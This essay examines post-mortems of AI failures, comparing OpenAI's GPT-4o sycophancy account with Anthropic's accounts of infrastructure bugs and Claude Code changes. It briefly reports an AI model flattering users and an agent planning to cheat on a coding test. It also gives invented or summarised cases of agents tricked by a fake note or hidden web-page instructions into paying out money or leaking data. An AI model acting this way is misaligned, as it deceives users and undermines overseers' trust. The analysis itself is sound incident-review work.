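# Post-mortems and record-keeping after AI system failures

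## What is a post-mortem, and why are AI failures hard to explain?

A post-mortem is a document written after a failure that explains what happened, why, and what will change. Engineers write them when websites go down, and air accident investigators publish a longer and more formal equivalent. AI companies now publish them too, for outages and for models that behave badly. The organisation that built or ran the system usually writes the account, and it also holds most of the records an outsider would need to check the account.

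Most post-mortems include a timeline, the impact on users, the causes, how people detected and responded to the problem, and a list of actions with an owner for each. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its *Site Reliability Workbook*, has a good example. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers. The software wiped the rack's disks, then failed at a later step, so they ran it again. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, which a bug made the software treat as "no filter". Within minutes it had wiped all of Google's machines of that type worldwide. Traffic fell back on Google's main data centres, few users noticed the slower connections, and reinstalling the machines took two days. Google names two causes, the bug and the weak limits on how much the automation could do at once.

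The chapter compares a deliberately bad post-mortem of this outage with a good one. The bad version came out four months late. Its only number is the outage's duration, one employee gets all the blame, and the only preventive action is to make humans less error-prone. The good version came out within a week and included traffic data. Each of its actions has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check, such as a new alert that fires when more than a set share of machines goes offline.

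### From air accidents to software

The practice is older than software. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standard for air accident investigation in Annex 13. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) restates the annex's rule that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and that any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, from the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, lists the four parts of the final report as factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Keeping the facts apart from the analysis lets a reader who rejects the investigators' reasoning still work from their facts.

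John Allspaw argued for blameless reviews of software failures in a 2012 essay for the online marketplace Etsy, later reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In a blameless review, participants ask why people's actions seemed sensible at the time, and managers do not punish honest mistakes. Engineers must be free to say what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. If they fear punishment, they leave these details out. Managers then know less about how the work is done, hidden weaknesses remain, and the next error becomes more likely. Allspaw argues this from experience and gives no figures. The essay also offers little practical advice, which Etsy (2016) set out to provide in a guide for people who run these reviews.

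Google took up the same idea in an earlier chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, in its book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, and tells its engineers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. It also advises teams to decide before any failure what will trigger a post-mortem. Common triggers include data loss, downtime or degradation that users can see, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem by hand.

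A blameless approach still treats some acts as blameworthy. The psychologist James Reason, whose work on accidents underlies much of this literature, wanted organisations to agree on where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, cited a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless. At that rate, an organisation that punished every lapse would punish about nine blameless lapses for each blameworthy one.

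### Why investigators look for several causes

In Reason's model of accidents, the one most people know, a hazardous system has many layers of defence, including alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and written procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes open, close and move. Harm usually follows only when holes in many layers briefly line up. The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are mostly short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl, the operators broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another. Reason sees these acts as the trigger and thinks an inquiry that looks only at them misses the history behind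 them.

An invented case shows how this works for an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. An online shop lets an agent answer complaints and issue refunds. Its instructions allow refunds only for goods that arrived damaged, and the payment tool should reject any refund above £100. Every refund is held for an hour, and large ones trigger an alert to an employee who can cancel them. One night a customer pastes in a fake note from a manager, the agent acts on it, and £4,000 leaves the shop's account. Someone had lifted the £100 limit during a sale and never restored it, and the alert went to an employee who had left the company in the spring.

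The shop would have kept its money if any one of the three faults had been absent. A reviewer who wants a single root cause will probably pick the agent's gullibility, because it is the most striking. If the shop then rewrites the agent's instructions but doesn't add the missing limit or fix the dead mailbox, a different trick could cause another loss.

Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* calls naming a root cause after an accident "fundamentally wrong" because an overt failure requires several faults at once. Allspaw's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012) adopts this view, holding that a failure needs every one of its causes and that none is enough alone. Investigators therefore often speak of contributing factors, conditions that made a failure possible or more likely without being its only cause. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, wants accident reports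 to drop the word "causes". Its *removal of causes in final reports* argues that people would then read the reports more thoroughly and see that a complex failure cannot be explained in a few lines. Annex 13 still allows either "causes" or "contributing factors". Google's engineers still write "root cause", though often in the plural.

The layered model can lead reviewers to miss some AI failures. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-events model, along with a 1930s picture of accidents as falling dominoes, and warns that a model's assumptions shape what an analysis finds. A reviewer who looks for broken barriers will find some, but can more easily miss failures in which every part did what its makers intended.

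### Hindsight

Anyone who writes a post-mortem already knows the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how this knowledge affects judgement in three experiments in 1975, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group got only the passage. Four other groups also got a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but for three of them the sentence was false.

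Students without the extra sentence put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%, although they were asked to judge from the passage. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one, people who had been told the outcome rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

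The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which side they believed had won. One sentence in the passage described British officers who learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A reviewer who reads old warnings after a disaster also knows the outcome, so a message that was one of hundreds now looks like the one that mattered.

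In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They overestimated what they would have known. In the third, they overestimated what other people had known. A reviewer who decides that an engineer should have seen the failure coming is doing something similar.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in a wide range of experiments and real settings, so the two failures are weak grounds for ignoring it. The retrospective also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping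 them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. A timeline can help with that reconstruction if it records what each person could see at each moment and leaves out what the reviewers learned later.

### What is different about AI

A November 2025 post-mortem collected by the software developer Simon Willison shows how well the method can work on ordinary software. At the network company Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file. The software that read the file failed because the new size exceeded its limit. An engineer can find that limit in the code and change it.

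Developers produce a modern AI model's behaviour through training rather than by writing it line by line. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model over a great many examples until its outputs come closer to what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model (the deployer), then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. Developers also run evaluations, mostly before release, to test what the model can do or how it behaves. After a failure, a reviewer can read the system prompt and the surrounding code line by line, but can't trace learned behaviour to a particular line. To explain that behaviour, the reviewer has to form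 a hypothesis about the training and test it, which can mean training the model again.

The same input can also give different outputs. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so rerunning a failed conversation may not reproduce the failure. If a prompt causes a failure once in 200 runs, an investigator who tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Hardware adds to the variation. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments, and in August and September 2025 three bugs in this infrastructure intermittently made answers worse. A reviewer can therefore rarely say that a failure would not have happened without a given factor, and more often can say only that the factor made the failure more frequent.

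An AI system can also fail without crashing. A model can give bad advice in fluent sentences while the servers show no errors. During Anthropic's problems, the company's evaluations missed the decline that users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Under Google's criteria, the monitoring failure alone would call for a post-mortem in many of those cases.

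Changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic in April 2025, the company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Searching for broken barriers works badly for this kind of failure. Testing for it also takes many trials, because five changes have 26 possible combinations of two or more, and testing each change alone covers none of them.

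Finally, no single party holds all the evidence. In the refund case, the model's developer knows how it was trained, the shop has the system prompt and the payment tool's settings, and only the customer knows where the fake note came from. Sidhu and colleagues say more generally that no one actor can see every sign of harm. Access can be limited even inside one company. Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

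Investigators can still look for contributing factors under these conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these factors into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are lapses in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Suppose an agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Poor input filtering is a system factor and the web page is a contextual one, and each suggests a different repair, often by a different company. An agent cannot recall in a review meeting what it expected to happen, as Allspaw's engineers could. The nearest substitute is its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI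 agent whose trace contained its plan to cheat on a coding test.

### Incidents and near misses

Before anyone writes a post-mortem, someone has to decide whether the event warrants one, and definitions of an AI incident differ. Others have widely borrowed the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard.

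A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore does not count as an incident under the OECD's definition. The European Union's AI Act likewise defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes cases in which harm nearly occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers one kind of event even if no one is injured, in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

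If the shop's alert had reached someone in time, the £4,000 would have stayed where it was, and under the OECD's definition there would have been no incident. But the agent would still have been easy to deceive, and the £100 limit would still have been missing. Reason called such near misses "free lessons" and held that an organisation must study them in detail to find the traps that repeatedly catch people. Established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. They also leave open how to count repeated failures. One bad model update can cause failures in thousands of conversations, which a database may record as one incident or as thousands.

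## What do AI companies' own post-mortems explain, and what do they omit?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published three unusually detailed post-mortems. In each case, the service kept running but its answers got worse, and the company's tests did not catch the problem before users complained. Each time, the company investigated itself. The accounts can be compared on what failed, what evidence the company showed, which cause it named, who made the decisions and what it left out.

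### OpenAI on GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and on Monday began returning everyone to an earlier version.

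OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the night of April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The explanation did not describe how the company had tested the update or who had approved it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin".

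OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI builds an update from many small adjustments to training, which it tests separately and then combines. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

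Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal rates an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal rates them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62, so training favours honesty. At 50%, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so training favours flattery. The two answers score the same at about 43%. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it published neither the weight given to each signal nor any test data, so readers can't check whether the thumbs signal was enough by itself.

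OpenAI presented this only as an early assessment. It had seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, later gave a simpler explanation. In their account, teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked.

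The update's system prompt may also have contributed. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists quote Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI's May 2 post mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

The post is more informative about the decision to launch. OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the evaluations used to decide whether an update ships measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and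 later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was harder to interpret at the time than it seems in hindsight. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and relying on a qualitative judgement feels risky. OpenAI didn't say how often testers had objected to earlier updates, which makes its decision to overrule them hard to judge. It was a reasonable bet if they had felt uneasy about several updates that turned out fine, but a worse decision if they rarely objected.

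OpenAI's post also did not say who decided to launch the update. It uses "we" throughout, which suits a blameless review but hides which teams wanted the launch and why. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide some of these details. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but gives no further detail about them.

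The two accounts are hard to reconcile on how much attention sycophancy received before the launch. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the launch. These statements can both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk "for a while". But readers could not tell from the post that a team consulted on the launch had set up a channel about sycophancy.

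The Georgetown brief lists questions that were still open in July 2025: who had authorised the release, which metrics and thresholds it had to meet, how the update had scored on them, and what internal messages and reports showed about OpenAI's knowledge of the risk before April 25. The brief also notes that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised better testing and release notes but did not say whether it would keep using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. Three days earlier, it had said only that it was revising how it used feedback.

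The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had described in a post as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

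### Anthropic on three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem concerns faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models. Users first heard about them in short status notices. Willison (2025) quotes one from about September 9 in *Anthropic status*, in which the company said that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to its Sonnet 4 model between August 5 and September 4, and that the company had rolled out a fix. On September 12, Anthropic promised a technical post-mortem in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and it added a link to the post-mortem five days later.

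Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gave figures in place of "a small percentage". Starting on August 5, some requests to Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally sent many more short requests to those machines. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

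About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends so many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the errors clustered. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go to the same one, so some users had far more misrouted requests that month than the average. The status notice was accurate, but a Claude Code user who read it would have underestimated their chance of being affected.

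The post-mortem also corrects the notice's account of when the problem ended. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4 and completed the rollout on its own platform by September 16, about a week after it had declared the incident resolved in the notice.

Another bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2.

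The last bug had the longest history, starting in December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude's software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token from its list of candidates when it was set to always choose that token. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they took to be the root cause. Different steps of the calculation rounded numbers to different precision, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

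They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, which reached users once the workaround was gone. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. In Reason's terms, the fault was a latent condition, and repairing a smaller problem removed the layer of defence in front of it.

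The evidence for this part is the best in any of the three accounts. Anthropic showed the December patch and two short programs, one that reproduces the rounding problem and one that reproduces the top-k fault. It had sent the second program to the engineers who maintain the TPU compiler. It reported that it had confirmed the fault on its Haiku 3.5 model and had seen complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It also said it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. The post gives the new code's release date as August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another.

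Anthropic was equally frank about how slowly it diagnosed the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

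Anthropic gave the shares of traffic affected by the routing bug but no such figures for the other two bugs. It also didn't say how much worse the affected answers were, so a reader can't tell whether a misrouted request produced a slightly weaker answer or a useless one. It named no decision-makers, but this matters less than in OpenAI's case because Anthropic explained why it removed the workaround, which was the key decision.

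Some users had suspected Anthropic of reducing model quality to save computing power. In the post, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and that bugs alone had caused the problems. The bug reports make this explanation believable because they give a date, a mechanism and a fix for each fault, but they don't rule out other causes. A change to how Anthropic handled server load did make quality worse by accident, so the denial is a statement about Anthropic's intentions.

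Developers mostly welcomed the post. In *Anthropic*, Willison appreciated the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the discussion turned to how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

### Anthropic on Claude Code

In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. On April 23 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

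| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect | Reversed or fixed, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Very long waits that made the program look frozen | Less thinking, and users found Claude Code less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Old reasoning cleared once when a user returns after an hour or more | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
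| April 16 | System prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | The new Opus 4.7 model was wordy | A 3% drop on one evaluation | April 20 |

Anthropic cut reasoning effort deliberately and expected this to reduce quality somewhat, although it wrote in the post, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and Anthropic wrote that longer thinking generally gives better output. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long delays and made users' allowances last longer. The company later called the cut "the wrong tradeoff".

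The two statements are consistent if "models" means only the trained networks, which Anthropic did not change, and not the settings under which a product runs them. Few customers would make that distinction, since a coding assistant that writes weaker code is a worse product whichever part the company changed. In Anthropic's favour, users could switch back to high effort, though most kept the new default.

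Anthropic disclosed the cut. In the release notes for the version that introduced it, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, the company called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", and a message inside the program explained the change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) is therefore too harsh in describing all three changes as silent. The criticism fits the word limits better, since they do not appear in the April 16 entries of Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the public change log for Claude Code.

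Many users doubted the stated motive. Demand for Claude had grown very fast, and they suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had written on Hacker News, as bcherny, that medium effort was a good point on a curve that weighed intelligence against "latency/cost". Cost could mean the users' allowances, the company's computing bill or both. When Nolan (2026) asked the company about the suspicion for *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, it acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but maintained that the problems had "specific technical causes". The same change shortens users' waits and lowers the company's bill, so the public evidence can't separate the motives, though internal messages from the weeks before March 4 might.

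Anthropic explained why it took so long to find the bug that cleared Claude's reasoning. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which automated tests rarely imitate. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

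Afterwards, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic is improving its review tool because of this result. However, the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic did not say how often Opus 4.7 reports bugs in correct code.

Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks without seeing a loss. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A difference that small is hard to detect. By the standard formula, an engineer needs about 3,800 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% success rate from a 67% one. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, say how many attempts it made, or specify whether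 the 3% is a relative drop or one in percentage points.

Outsiders' figures were much larger. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The two numbers are compatible because Anthropic's covers only the word limits, while Kennedy's covers everything that went wrong, on a measure that combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Nolan's article gives no method for the 47%. Most of Anthropic's customers would have wanted an estimate of the combined effect of its three changes, but the company didn't publish one.

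The post did little to calm people who had complained for weeks. Nolan reports that some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were mostly to blame. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". LeadDev criticized the timing, because developers need to know that a tool is faulty while they are relying on it, and even a good explanation several weeks later is too late for that.

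### Which claims can an outsider check?

Anthropic published the exact word limits from its system prompt, so anyone who pays for access to the models can run coding tasks with and without them. They can also compare medium with high effort. A compiler engineer with access to TPUs could test for the top-k fault. Outsiders could not run similar tests on OpenAI's April update once the company had withdrawn it. The most credible part of OpenAI's post is its admission that it overruled its own testers, because the admission embarrassed the company and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later heard much the same story from employees.

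Some dates in Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem seem to conflict with the company's own change log. Anthropic wrote that it had reversed the effort cut on April 7 and had resolved everything by April 20, in version 2.1.116 of Claude Code. The change log entry for April 7 restores high effort for business customers and people who pay by usage, but does not mention Pro and Max, the subscriptions for individuals. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), a summary of that week's releases, lists a change in the default from medium to high effort for Pro and Max users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, this change came one version after the one in which Anthropic said everything was resolved. Unless Anthropic had already changed the setting from its own servers, many individual subscribers stayed on medium effort for about two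 weeks longer than the post-mortem implies.

One user's report of a failed repair is weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites a Reddit user who still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", is not the wording Anthropic added on April 16, so the company may well have removed the limits as it said.

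Most of the important numbers come from records that only the companies hold. An outsider can't check whether 16% of requests were misrouted in the worst hour, whether OpenAI's evaluations looked good before the launch, or whether medium effort scored only slightly lower. The claim that a company never degrades a model on purpose is even harder to check, because an investigator would need a record of every change to the models and their settings, with the reasons people gave at the time.

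It is also hard to tell whether a list of causes is complete. Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the causes "in full". But Cherny, again posting as bcherny, had reported on five sessions submitted by a dissatisfied user a few hours after his first explanation in early April. All five had run at high effort, so the lower default could not explain them. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number, and was correct on the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which had become the default in February and lets the model decide how long to think. He said the team was investigating. Some users who switched the feature off saw a great improvement, and at least one saw none.

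The post-mortem of April 23 does not mention adaptive thinking. The team may have ruled it out, or may not have finished investigating. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, had audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found the model editing code more and researching it less. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo linked the decline to another February change, which hid Claude's reasoning from users weeks before the earliest change in Anthropic's account. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that it had also removed the reasoning from the logs on users' machines, which could have misled the analysis. That objection applies to Laurenzo's estimates of how deeply Claude was thinking, but not to the shift from research to editing, because the logs still recorded which tools Claude used.

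## How does self-interest shape an account of failure?

A company can give readers the wrong idea about its failures without writing anything false, for example by choosing which failures to write about. OpenAI and Anthropic published their three post-mortems after users had complained in public, so those accounts are poor evidence of how either company handles failures that outsiders don't notice.

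The starting date of a timeline also affects what seems to have caused the failure. In the refund case, a timeline that begins with the customer's fake note makes the loss look like fraud, while one that begins with the sale, when someone lifted the £100 limit, makes it look like careless management. Anthropic's timeline for Claude Code starts after the February changes that some users blamed.

A writer can also answer a narrower question than the one readers are asking, as Anthropic did when it denied that it degrades its models on purpose.

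Most failures have several contributing factors, so a writer can stress the one that is least damaging to admit. The shop can blame the model for relying on the note, and the model's developer can blame the shop for the missing limit, and both will be right. Managers may also prefer to hear that a good plan was badly carried out, because this protects whoever approved the plan.

Vague wording also helps a company, such as the "small percentage" of requests in Anthropic's status notice. So does the choice of when to publish. A company that waits until the repair is finished can present the problem and the solution together. Publishing early is riskier because the company may not know the facts yet and may be reluctant to correct itself later.

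### Do companies blame outside causes?

A writer can do most of this without meaning to deceive anyone. Management researchers have looked for the same self-serving tendency in annual reports, where executives explain the year's results to shareholders. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) found that executives tended to credit good results to the company and blame bad ones on outside conditions.

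One such letter is weak evidence of bias, since a company that blames a recession may be right, and a researcher would need to know the true cause to show otherwise. The pattern across many companies is stronger evidence, because outside conditions both help and hurt companies, but executives mention them more readily when they hurt.

The two main explanations for the pattern are that executives are protecting their image or that they believe what they write. Someone who planned for success will naturally see a good year as the result of the plan and a bad year as the result of something that got in its way. Bettman and Weitz's data did not settle which explanation is right. Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, found support for image protection. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman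 and Weitz's study on 208 Singaporean reports from 1985 and 1994 and found the same pattern, but these data fitted sincere belief better.

Penalties for misleading statements in post-mortems might deter executives who are managing their image, but they would do little for an engineer who sincerely overlooks a flaw in their own plan. That engineer needs a reviewer who had no part in the plan.

Accepting blame can also be self-serving. In a 1984 study, Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of annual reports from companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility more often, for both good and bad results, and seemed reluctant to blame events they could not control. When they did, they also announced executive changes, which implied that someone was dealing with the problem. Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers had little control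 over results and took the blame to look as if they had more. The companies that used this strategy later performed better.

In 2004, Lee, Peterson and Tiedens reported a similar benefit for companies that took responsibility for poor results in their annual reports. According to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, these companies had higher stock prices a year later, with a gap in returns of 14% to 19%. Lee suggested that a company seems more in control when its managers accept blame. If bad management caused the loss, better management can prevent the next one, whereas a company that blames the economy can only hope the economy improves.

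The study can't show that the admissions raised the stock prices. Competent managers may be better both at finding their own mistakes and at running a company, and some may admit a mistake only once they have fixed it. Most companies in the study still tended to blame outside causes, despite the apparent reward. Tiedens told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that many executives struggle to consider that they may have contributed to poor performance. Managers and shareholders also have conflicting interests, because shareholders may gain from an admission while the manager who made the mistake may lose their job over it.

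A company's admission of fault is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it first appears. OpenAI's admission about the GPT-4o launch and Anthropic's about reasoning effort both concerned decisions that the company controlled and had already reversed. Lee's theory predicts that investors will like this kind of admission.

### How many AI incidents reach investors?

US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do this in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face legal liability for misleading statements. These filings are therefore the most likely place for companies to write about their AI failures under legal pressure to be accurate.

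Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often companies disclose AI incidents in their filings. They started with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in those filings. For three more, Chincholikar and Chawla found a related lawsuit or investigation but no clear description of the incident, although a second coder classified all three differently. In 278 cases, the company discussed the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm in general terms, but it discussed both in only 84 of these. They found nothing relevant for the other 22.

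The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had large costs or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment connected with the suspension and restructuring of Cruise, its driverless-taxi company. The filings included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

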